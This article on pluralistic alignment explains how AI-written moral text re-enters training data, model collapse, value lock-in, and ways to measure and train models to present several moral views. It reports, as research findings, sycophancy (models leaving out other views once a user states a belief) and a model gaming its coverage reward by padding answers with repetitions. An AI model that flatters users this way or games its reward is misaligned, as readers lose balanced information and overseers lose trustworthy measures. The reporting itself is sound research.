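# Pluralistic AI answers and the diversity of moral writing

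## How AI-written moral text becomes training data, and three ways to answer a moral question

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of AI research on building systems that serve people with differing values. Researchers usually study this with large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these assistants moral questions, such as whether to report a friend, how much to give to charity, or whether eating meat is wrong. Thoughtful people disagree about many of these questions, so a developer has to settle, on purpose or by default, how the assistant handles the disagreement. The assistant can give a single verdict as its own. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) formalized three alternatives in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*: the model can present many views, take the view a user asks for, or vary its answers as a population's answers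 vary.

The choice matters more because some of the answers end up on the web, which developers use to train later models. The moral corpus, the body of written moral argument and judgment from which models learn, now comes from both people and earlier models.

### From forum post to training set

The loop starts with people writing in places such as the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was in the wrong. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 22,451 posts from the forum from the second half of 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies, nearly all of which give a judgment and a reason. Developers gather this kind of text, and much else, in large web crawls. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the writers often don't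 know they are contributing.

In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over the collected text (15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3) and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Good prediction requires getting frequencies right, so this stage pushes a model toward expressing opinions about as often as they occur in the text.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers therefore train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually apply some form of preference training. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those preferences as a numerical reward. The developer then adjusts the assistant toward high-reward answers while penalizing it for drifting too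 far from its pre-trained state.

Proportions tend to go wrong at this stage. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard result that the optimum multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher because a slight majority of annotators preferred it, that answer becomes about seven times as likely as the other at β = 10, and about four hundred times as likely at β = 30.

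Dierking and colleagues use the term "default collapse" for when a model's answers to neutral questions concentrate on one perspective. They deliberately caused it by training three models to favor one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The experiment shows that one-sided training pushes models toward default collapse, but commercial assistants learn from a mixture of objectives, so it doesn't show how far any deployed assistant has moved in that direction.

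Once the finished assistant is answering the public, its text spreads by two routes, the first of which is direct publication. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the mistakes of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was highest (27.5 percent) on the least-linked sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal pages, and lowest (11.6 percent) on the most central ones. The share may be even higher among new sites. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*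 reports a study which found that about 35 percent of English-language sites new by mid-2025 were wholly or partly AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues counted pages of every kind, so their figure is at best a rough guide to the share within moral writing.

AI-written text also enters training data when people use models to revise their own prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and machine revisions of the same essays. It reports that human revisers shifted the meaning a little, in many directions, while all three models tested shifted it further and in a common direction. An essay that a person wrote and a model revised may still carry the person's name. Developers collect all of this text in their next crawl and use it for the next round of training.

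### Model collapse, and what adding data prevents

Researchers have mostly studied this loop as a threat to model quality. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each model's output pollutes the next model's training data. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the original distribution (its tails). In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variety. The main cause is finite sampling. If one text in twenty defends some view, a sample of twenty texts will miss that view about 36 percent of the time, and in a closed loop the next model has no example to recover it from.

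A closed loop is a strong assumption, since earlier text stays on the web when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption's effect in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training successive generations of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Test error rose from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. They also proved that, for linear models, error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates, however many generations follow. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a separate statistical analysis, with a limit of about 2.6 times the initial error.

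The point is not quite settled. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that mixing real and synthetic data does not generally remove the damage unless the synthetic share approaches zero. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any rise in error as collapse, while others count only a rise without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that models trained on accumulating data will not fail catastrophically, but that real tail data will be lost, though nobody can yet say how much or how fast.

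For moral writing, the second half of that forecast matters more. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured average error, and a model can keep its average error low while dropping things that few people say. There is a hint of this in their image experiment, where, after several generations of accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but minor details such as glasses and accessories seemed to have gone. A moral view that one person in twenty holds could disappear in the same way. Accumulation also protects less once someone filters the outputs. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that variety then shrinks even when old data stay in the pool.

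### The worry about values

The concern that such a loop might keep moral opinion from changing, as well as degrade text, predates ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, drew on earlier writers to warn of "value lock-in", in which a model that learns from the language of one moment may preserve that moment's norms after society has moved on. In one of their examples, English speakers once called any doctor "he" by default and now often say "they", but a model trained only on the older usage would keep using "he". They also described a feedback loop in which models repeat a norm, people adopt it in their own language, and it becomes more prominent in the data for future models. They presented this loop as a possibility and did not measure it.

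Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a mechanism and some data in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and a group of users all estimate an unknown number. The adviser and the users learn from each other, and each side treats the other as independent evidence, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. If there are N participants, including the adviser, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the adviser's trust in the users and the users' trust in the adviser, the group settles on a false answer whenever (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. For a hundred users, trust of slightly over 0.1 on each side is enough.

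Qiu and colleagues also studied real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and found sustained drops in the conceptual diversity of users' messages after new versions were released. In some cases diversity rose over time, which they think may reflect users learning to do more with the tool. The evidence is consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't establish one. The theorem also concerns a quantity with a true value, and many moral questions may not have one.

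Russo and colleagues provide the clearest picture of what homogenized moral text would look like. They kept 1,618 dilemmas from their Reddit collection, asked models to judge each one as many times as people had, and sorted the reasons into sixty moral values. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all mentions in the models' reasons and 35.2 percent in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Entropy, which measures how evenly a set is spread, averaged 0.46 for the models and 0.57 for people, on a scale from 0, when only one member remains, to 1.

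Nine of the ten leading values were the same on both lists. The models relied on the popular values without introducing new ones, and dropped the many less common ones. They also matched people's verdicts well where people agreed and badly where people were split, often repeating "acceptable" on the most evenly divided cases. Commenters on one forum represent only a narrow range of humanity, which if anything makes the gap more striking.

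"Homogenized" can mean two things here, and one can occur without the other. A single text may contain fewer views (less within-document variety), or texts may differ less from one another in the views they express (less between-document variety). A collection of one-sided pamphlets with different views has little variety within each document but a lot between documents.

### Four views on eating meat

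Sorensen and colleagues begin with a distinction between two sorts of answer. A correct answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or one with which the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of significant swaths of the population. For a question x, the Overton window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers:

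W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

They borrow the name from political science, where it refers to the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. They also allow a developer to impose further restrictions, for example for safety.

Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to eat meat, and suppose that a population divides as follows (the shares are invented):

- View A, 60 percent: eating meat is not wrong.
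- View B, 25 percent: it is wrong when the animals come from factory farms, and otherwise not.
- View C, 10 percent: it is wrong for anyone who has other food available.
- View D, 5 percent: it is wrong for everyone, including people with little else to eat.

Overton pluralism requires the model to present the whole window of reasonable answers (M(x) = W(x) in Sorensen and colleagues' notation), either as a set of answers or as a range answer, which combines them in one text. Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Steerable pluralism requires it to answer faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a religion or a school of ethics.

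| Design | One person asks | A thousand people ask |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | View A, as the assistant's own judgment | View A a thousand times |
| Overton pluralism | All four views in one answer | The same four views a thousand times |
| Distributional pluralism | One of the four views | A about 600 times, B 250, C 100, D 50 |
| Steerable pluralism | The view that follows from the chosen perspective | Whatever mixture the askers request |

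Preference training makes the single verdict likely to be the majority's, but it need not be. Coverage is the share of the distinct views that an answer represents. The single verdict covers one of the four views, and a complete range answer covers all four. Whether the range answer is complete depends on how large a significant swath must be, which Sorensen and colleagues do not specify. A developer who set the threshold at 10 percent would drop view D. Distributional pluralism keeps D however small its share, but each reader sees only one view and may not learn from the answer that the next person could get another.

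Steerable pluralism lets the user pick the perspective, but it doesn't fully avoid these choices, because many people will ask the question without naming a perspective and get the default answer. Models can also lose the ability to follow a perspective. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned one side of a disagreement became steadily worse at arguing the other on request. This was mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer belonged to the opposing side, and refusal explained only a small part of the failures. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability.

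People disagree about how these designs would affect the diversity of moral writing after several rounds of training on AI-written text. Supporters of range answers expect them to protect it, because every text on a subject would include view D, which a single verdict would leave out. Supporters of matching a population argue that a model that defends A in twelve answers out of twenty, and D in one, would roughly preserve the balance of opinion and produce separate texts that disagree with each other. Critics object that either design could freeze the set of views it is meant to keep open. Someone has to list the four views, or choose the population and sort its opinions, before the model can answer, and a thousand texts built on that list may teach the next model, and perhaps some readers, that no other views exist.

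## The case for presenting the range of reasonable views

Sorensen and colleagues argue that when a question has several reasonable answers and an assistant gives only one, its choice may be idiosyncratic or biased. Preference training magnifies slight differences in reward, so a small accident of training can determine which answer the assistant gives. The reader doesn't see how the answer was chosen. Sorensen and colleagues add that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice influences what people think afterward. Two people who ask an assistant about the same quarrel may therefore get opposite answers, both stated confidently.

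The omissions can also follow a pattern. *POW* (2025) audited political opinion in language models by giving them tasks designed to draw out their stances indirectly, then mapping the positions each would voice. Providers differed, but most models seemed unable or unwilling to argue for the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. The audit covers politics, where gaps are easier to map than in everyday morality.

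Sorensen and colleagues also regard disagreement among annotators as information, whereas preference training usually treats it as noise by fitting a model to an average annotator. They argue that an answer that considers several judgments encourages deliberation over spontaneous judgment, citing Kant and Rawls. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat and reads only view A is told that it is fine. If the answer also includes view B, the reader learns that for many people it depends on how the animal lived, and can consider whether they agree.

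Presenting the range of reasonable views would also keep rare views in the texts that later models train on, without anyone having to defend those views at length. If one text in ten presented a range of views that included view D, the chance that a sample of twenty texts missed D would fall from about 36 percent to about 4 percent. A list entry contains less detail than an argued defense, though, and a later model that learned about D from such lists might learn to mention it without learning to argue for it.

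### False balance

Critics of journalism use "false balance", or "bothsidesism", for coverage that gives two positions equal standing when the evidence heavily favors one. News reports that paired each climate scientist with a skeptic are a familiar example. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model could also create false balance if its developer draws the Overton window badly. A range answer with one paragraph for each of the four views on meat would give D a quarter of the space, although only 5 percent of the population supports it.

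Under Overton pluralism, an assistant should present a range of views only where no answer counts as correct. An answer counts as correct if people across backgrounds overwhelmingly agree on it, so an assistant asked whether slavery was wrong should simply say yes.

Under this definition, popularity alone can make an answer reasonable. Suppose a parent asks whether it is wrong to refuse a vaccine, and a tenth of the public thinks refusal is right because they believe the vaccine causes autism. That moral position has enough supporters to count as a significant swath, even though researchers have refuted the factual claim behind it. An honest answer that presents the range of views could report the position and say that its premise is false, but the definition does not require this. Sorensen and colleagues do allow the developer to remove unreasonable answers through further polling, a minimum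 level of support, or some other rule from above, which raises the question of who sets the rule.

Their more specific remedy is to state how much support or certainty each view has. The meat answer would then include the estimates that about six in ten people see nothing wrong with eating meat and about one in twenty think it wrong for everyone. Readers would still see D but would no longer assume that a quarter of the public holds it.

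The remedy has weaknesses. Its proposers acknowledge that the language models of 2024 struggled to express certainty accurately. Sorensen and colleagues also observe, in discussing how to match a population, that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether anyone has data on how often people give each answer. Without a poll, an assistant has to guess the shares, and a confident wrong figure might mislead more than no figure. A view's popularity also doesn't show how certain it is, because a poll measures how many people hold the view and not how good their reasons are. On moral questions, there may be no agreed scale for judging those reasons. The remedy therefore works best for contested questions that somebody has already surveyed. Sorensen and colleagues claim only that a pluralistic answer is fairer than a single one, and accept that it may never be completely neutral.

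### Surveying people and scoring the answers

Someone has to identify the range of views before an assistant can present it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar responses into clusters, and then filtering out the unreasonable ones. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out the survey and the clustering, and used the result to score eight assistants in a test they call OvertonBench.

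They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the country's population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The 60 questions came from two existing collections. Fifteen were political, on subjects such as the death penalty and student debt. The other 45 ranged over values and everyday life, and several were plainly moral, such as whether someone with no money and no job may steal from a supermarket to survive. Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question the participant did the following:

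- wrote a short statement of their own view;
- read the eight models' answers and rated from 1 to 5 how far each one represented their perspective;
- voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online tool for mapping opinion, grouped people who had voted alike into clusters, each standing for one view. The researchers preferred this to having a model sort the statements, because the participants themselves showed which views they considered the same. The clusters seem to mark real differences. When members voted on statements from their own cluster, they approved of 85 percent and disapproved of 6 percent. For statements from outside it, they approved of 49 percent and disapproved of 38 percent.

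An answer covers a view if the people in that view's group give it a mean rating of at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". Coverage is then a simple fraction:

Coverage(M, x) = number of views in W(x) that the answer M(x) covers ÷ number of views in W(x)

A model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions. This version counts every view equally, however few people hold it. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the size of the group that holds it.

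The gun control question, which produced six views, shows the difference between unweighted and weighted coverage. An answer that satisfies only the people who want stricter laws (about 61 percent of participants) and a group with a mixed position (about 5 percent) has an unweighted coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini received these scores, while the other seven models covered none of the six views.

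The averages, which the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, were low for every model.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.443 |
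| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.485 | 0.358 | 0.396 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.446 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.387 | 0.490 | 0.261 | 0.430 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.428 | 0.282 | 0.368 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarize the unweighted scores as 0.35 to 0.41. The ranking of the models means little, because only Gemma 3 differed reliably from the average on that measure, and the model that ranked first on the 45 general questions ranked last on the political ones.

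Answers that covered exactly one view per question would average 0.169, and all eight models scored higher than that. On the weighted measure, however, answers that always satisfied the largest group and nobody else would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. Most of the models therefore failed to satisfy even the largest group on many questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because people who hold the same view can still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

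They also pooled the models, counting a view as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied its group. Coverage rose to 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. Other models supplied much of what any one model left out, but almost a third of the views were not adequately stated in any of the eight answers.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the test itself. No model's coverage exceeded 0.75 on any political question. A person who reads a good range answer finds their own view in one paragraph and opposing views in the rest, and may well call that "partly represented". If so, 1.0 may be out of reach even for an answer that leaves nothing out. Small groups also make the scores less reliable. Participants on the question about firing government workers fell into 19 groups averaging about three people each, and a mean rating from three people is an unreliable measure of whether an answer has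 covered a view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds down to 3.6 and found that the top three models stayed the same, which supports the ranking more than the absolute scores.

### Newer models and political neutrality

All eight models came out between late 2024 and spring 2025, and repeating a study with 1,208 people for each new release would be slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore built an automated judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a participant's statement and their ratings of other answers to the same question, then predicted their rating of the answer being judged. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. That overall figure doesn't reliably indicate how well the judge ranks any single model. On the political questions, the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first among the eight, while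 the human ratings placed it seventh.

They used this judge to score three later models on the fifteen political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, both near the top with o4-mini. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, below every older model. By this judge's estimate, coverage on political questions had not generally risen with later releases.

Political neutrality, which several companies already pursue, does not guarantee that an answer covers the range of reasonable views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which Americans had judged whether models' answers leaned toward either party. Among the seven models and fifteen questions that the two studies shared, models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), though with so few models this could easily be chance. They also describe how Llama 4 Maverick,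 asked whether the government should restrict carbon emissions, recommended a balanced approach. That compromise is itself a single position, and it satisfied the three participants who wanted balance but neither of the other groups, of 49 and 8 people.

### Training a model to give the range

The simplest way to get a range answer is to ask for one. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest sampling a model many times on the same question and training it to write a synthesis of the results. The synthesis will reflect any defects in the model's samples. If preference training has cut view D to one answer in a hundred, twenty samples will miss it about 82 percent of the time, and the synthesis will then present three views as the whole range. Prompting for varied answers should reduce the problem if the model can still produce the rare ones.

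*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses a larger model to merge contributions from separate small models, trained on text from different communities, into one answer. An automated classifier checked how many of the relevant values appeared in each response across 3,132 situations, and people compared pairs of responses. The method can draw on views that one model has lost, but only if some community model contains them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that reweighting at the end cannot recover a perspective that is absent from the components.

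Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained single small models to give the range of reasonable views without being instructed to. They started from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations with a list of perspectives on each. They removed near-duplicates and added perspectives where a situation had fewer than five. Each model first learned to imitate 16,000 example answers, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Then, on 12,000 situations, the model wrote a group of answers to each prompt and a program scored them. The training algorithm adjusted the model toward the answers that scored above their group's average, with the usual penalty for drift.

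The score, or reward, had three parts:

- Coverage, worth up to 1.5, is the share of the listed perspectives that the answer matches. A separate model that measures similarity of meaning makes the matches, and each perspective in the answer can match only one on the list.
- Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, is the share of the answer's own perspectives that remain after the program merges those that say the same thing.
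- Format, worth up to 0.2, rewards the required layout and penalizes near-duplicate lines.

If the list has five perspectives and an answer offers four, two of which paraphrase each other, the answer has at best a coverage of 3/5 and a uniqueness of 3/4.

Fu and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones prompted to give several views, and with their own rebuild of the modular system. The first column of results below gives the average probability, as a percentage, that an answer entails a listed perspective. The second gives results from an adapted version of OvertonBench.

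| System | ValuePrism perspectives | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after Overton training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several views | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| *Modular Pluralism*, rebuilt | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training helped. An even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 46.7 on the first test, 37 percent higher than GPT-OSS-20B and 19 percent higher than the modular system. The trained models also wrote shorter answers than the prompted ones, so length does not explain their gains in coverage.

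The uniqueness reward seems to be the reason. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the answers kept getting longer after the twentieth training step, and the model padded its list with repetitions to increase coverage. Weighting uniqueness too heavily also hurt performance. When the two rewards had equal weight, the score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The weak point is the reference list, whose entries Fu and colleagues call human perspectives, though a chatbot wrote them and people reviewed them afterward. They acknowledge that the list may favor the values of majority groups. A model that scores well on it has learned to reproduce views that an earlier model generated and reviewers did not reject. On the adapted OvertonBench, whose views come from people, the trained 8-billion-parameter model still scored much higher than its untrained version but no longer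 beat GPT-5.4. Those scores come from a different automated judge and an adjusted procedure, so GPT-5.4's 0.441 does not show that it did better than the 2025 models, which people scored at 0.35 to 0.41.

### Why coverage needs validity

A model can raise its coverage by listing everything it can think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, which measures how many of the views in an answer have human support. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set in the answer, then:

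Coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

Suppose an answer on eating meat gives the four views and adds four that nobody holds. Its coverage is 1.0 and its validity is 0.5. An answer that gives only views A and B has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1.0. Paraphrases need to be merged before the views are counted, since otherwise a model could state view A four ways and appear to offer four views.

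Low validity is one form of false balance, since the answer treats positions with no standing as if they had some. Neither of the main efforts on range answers guards against it directly. The reward that Fu and colleagues used penalizes repetition, but an invented perspective that is distinct from the others lowers neither coverage nor uniqueness. OvertonBench measures whether each group thinks an answer represents it, but not whether the answer also contains views that no group holds. An invented view would lower the model's score only if it annoyed readers enough to lower their ratings. Training a model directly on either measure, without a validity term, would reward it for including views but would not address the false-balance objection.

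The validity term counts against any view that the reference group does not yet support, including a new and good one. This is part of what worries critics who expect a range of views to become a canonical list. The measure also depends on whom the researchers asked because, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, the people who propose the views and those who judge them defensible shape the target. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only four met their criteria for research on Overton pluralism. All four used a single population as the reference, without measuring coverage separately for particular countries or social groups. A high score on OvertonBench would show that an answer covers the views of Americans in the mid-2020s, but the answer may still leave out positions that are common elsewhere.

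### When the user has already taken a side

Both tests so far gave the model only a question. Real users often reveal what they think, and a model that tends to agree with them (sycophancy) may then leave out other views. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, using a method called PluralEval. They collected about 1,200 Reddit discussion threads, broke the comments into single claims, and grouped the claims that made the same point. They then checked how many of these groups a model's answer covered. Coverage fell systematically when the prompt included the user's own belief.

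According to the argument from deliberation, people with firm opinions have the most to gain from an answer that presents the range of reasonable views, but this result suggests that they are less likely to get one. The result also matters for published text, because people who ask a model to help with an essay have usually told it what the essay will argue.

PluralEval avoids one limit of OvertonBench because it uses comments that people wrote for each other and not for a study, but it has other limits. Peer reviewers of the paper by Mundada and colleagues noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the authors agreed to present their results as specific to that platform. One reviewer objected that the method mostly records whether a view is present and not how common it is, and argued that an Overton window should account for both. The area chair asked for evidence that people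 see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. OvertonBench already provides this evidence because its scores are people's ratings.

The reviews also describe a result that weakens the proposed fix for false balance. When Mundada and colleagues asked models to rank the views in a thread by popularity, the models ranked them inaccurately. An assistant that cannot tell which views are common will misstate the support for each, so when it presents a range of views, it would have to take the figures from a survey.

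*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that the collapse into agreement reinforces itself, because users reward agreement, their preferences go into the training data for the next model, and that model agrees even more readily. In the paper's test, two leading models showed a shortfall in pluralistic behavior under structured pressure in conversation. The test did not measure the feedback through later training, which the paper infers from how preference data work.

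### One answer and many

OvertonBench, PluralEval and the tests of Overton training all score one answer at a time, so they measure variety within an answer, not across answers. An assistant that gave everyone the same complete list of views would get full marks on every question. If it instead gave each person one view, in proportion to how common each view is in the population, each answer would score near the bottom, even though the answers together covered every view.

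The pooled figure from OvertonBench is a partial exception, because it shows that eight differing answers together cover far more than any one of them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes another study, by Majer and colleagues, that compared sets of model outputs with equally large sets of human-written book reviews, looking at which perspectives appeared and how often. Applying that design to moral writing would show whether a set of answers presenting a range of views contains as many views as a set of human essays of the same size.

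## The case for matching how a population judges

An assistant built for distributional pluralism gives each person one judgment, and its answers across many people split in the same proportions as the views of a chosen population. If a thousand people asked about eating meat, about 50 would get an answer defending view D, which 5 percent of the invented population holds. If the assistant drew each answer independently, that number would fall between 36 and 64 about 95 percent of the time.

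The strongest argument for this design is about the text that the thousand answers would form. Fifty of them would defend D at full length, with reasons and replies to objections, where a thousand range answers might only list it. The separate answers would also record how common each view is, because A would appear twelve times as often as D in a model's training data, without anyone having to estimate the shares and write them down. The texts would also disagree with each other, unlike a thousand copies of one list.

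Sorensen and colleagues note that pre-training already pushes a model toward giving different answers in the proportions people do, so a developer who wants proportional answers is partly trying to preserve an existing tendency. But they had narrower uses in mind than answering the public's moral questions, such as simulating a population, trying out survey questions, or studying the internet as a cultural record. They also warn that random variation is unwelcome where a model's behavior needs tight control.

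### Measuring the match

The simplest measure applies when there are only two possible judgments. For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who called the behavior acceptable with the share of the model's answers that did:

Δ = |P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable)|

Suppose 16 of 32 people think it acceptable to skip a sister's wedding, and the model rates it acceptable in 28 of 32 attempts. The shares are 0.50 and 0.875, so Δ is 0.375. For this dilemma, Δ would be 0 if the shares matched and 0.5 if the model always gave the same verdict.

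Questions with more than two answers need a measure that compares whole distributions, and researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon distance. It takes the people's distribution P and the model's distribution Q, averages them to get a midpoint M, and measures how far each lies from M:

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The sums are over the possible answers. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the question about meat, the calculation is as follows.

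| Model's answers (A, B, C, D), percent | Distance from the population (60, 25, 10, 5) |
|---|---|
| 60, 25, 10, 5 | 0 |
| 63, 26, 11, 0 | 0.16 |
| 90, 10, 0, 0 | 0.35 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.49 |

The model in the second row never gives view D, yet its distance is small because D was a small part of the distribution. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a model still gives rare views.

### Where models and people part

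Models learn from Reddit, so a model might match a forum's verdicts because it has memorized the threads. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms and then asked it three times whether the retelling came from r/AmITheAsshole. They kept only the 7.2 percent of posts that it never recognized, which left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments.

The researchers tested ten models, all released in early 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o1 came closest to the human shares, missing by 23 percentage points on average, and the worst model missed by 34. A panel that drew its answers from all ten missed by 22. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would miss by roughly 25 points, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity.

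The misses were largest where commenters split almost evenly, at about 34 points for the GPT models and about 30 for the panel. If people split 50 to 50, a 34-point miss means the model splits 84 to 16. The GPT models did slightly worse when told to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender, or with a political leaning inferred from commenters' posting histories.

Russo and colleagues had more success when they varied the values the model reasoned from. In their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, they first count how often people appeal to each of the sixty values when discussing a given topic. For each judgment, they draw a small profile from those frequencies, such as three weighted values, and prompt the model to judge the case by that profile. One prompt about a family quarrel might stress honesty and the next harmony.

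The average error fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The reasons became more varied along with the verdicts. The ten most common values fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent of mentions, and entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for people. Profiles built from six broad moral categories, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, so the detail seems to matter. The main reservation is that the researchers took their frequencies from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those given for the test dilemmas, so the results don't show how well the method would do on a topic nobody had discussed.

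### What post-training does to the proportions

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesized that post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference training) makes the distribution of a model's answers less like that of people's answers. They compared pre-trained (base) models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice survey questions. The Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality test, where they could not confirm that the two versions were a matched pair. They called the results initial support for their hypothesis.

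Later work mostly agrees with them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behavior better than post-trained models did in almost every direct comparison. Across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the base versions improved while the gap between base and post-trained versions widened. But in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), post-training a small open model brought it closer to people on one international survey and moved it further away on two others. *SimBench* (2025) may explain some of the disagreement. It found that base models were more accurate on questions that divide people, as contested moral questions do, while post-trained models did better on questions where people agree.

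Post-trained models still contain information about what people think. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states the population's shares directly. The paper tests three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 questions about economic opinion. It measures error by Wasserstein distance, which counts misplaced answers more heavily the further off they are on the answer scale. In the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the base model was better at emulation, with an error of 0.443 compared with 0.643 for the post-trained model. The post-trained model was better at estimation, with an error of 0.347 compared with 0.460.

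Emulation matters more for the moral corpus, because a model can correctly report that 5 percent of people hold view D and still never write a defense of it. Measured by word pairs, the post-trained models' interview answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' answers were. It is unknown whether the same trade-off holds for the most capable assistants, because their developers don't release the base versions.

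Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, examined which stage of training reduces the variety in models' answers. She gave models short descriptions of respondents to the World Values Survey in twelve countries, asked them to predict each person's answers, and divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama base model scored 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. The ratio was 0.59 after supervised instruction tuning and rose slightly, to 0.64, after preference training. In this family of models, most of the loss came before preference training began, so changing only the preference data would not have addressed it.

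### Three ways to restore the proportions

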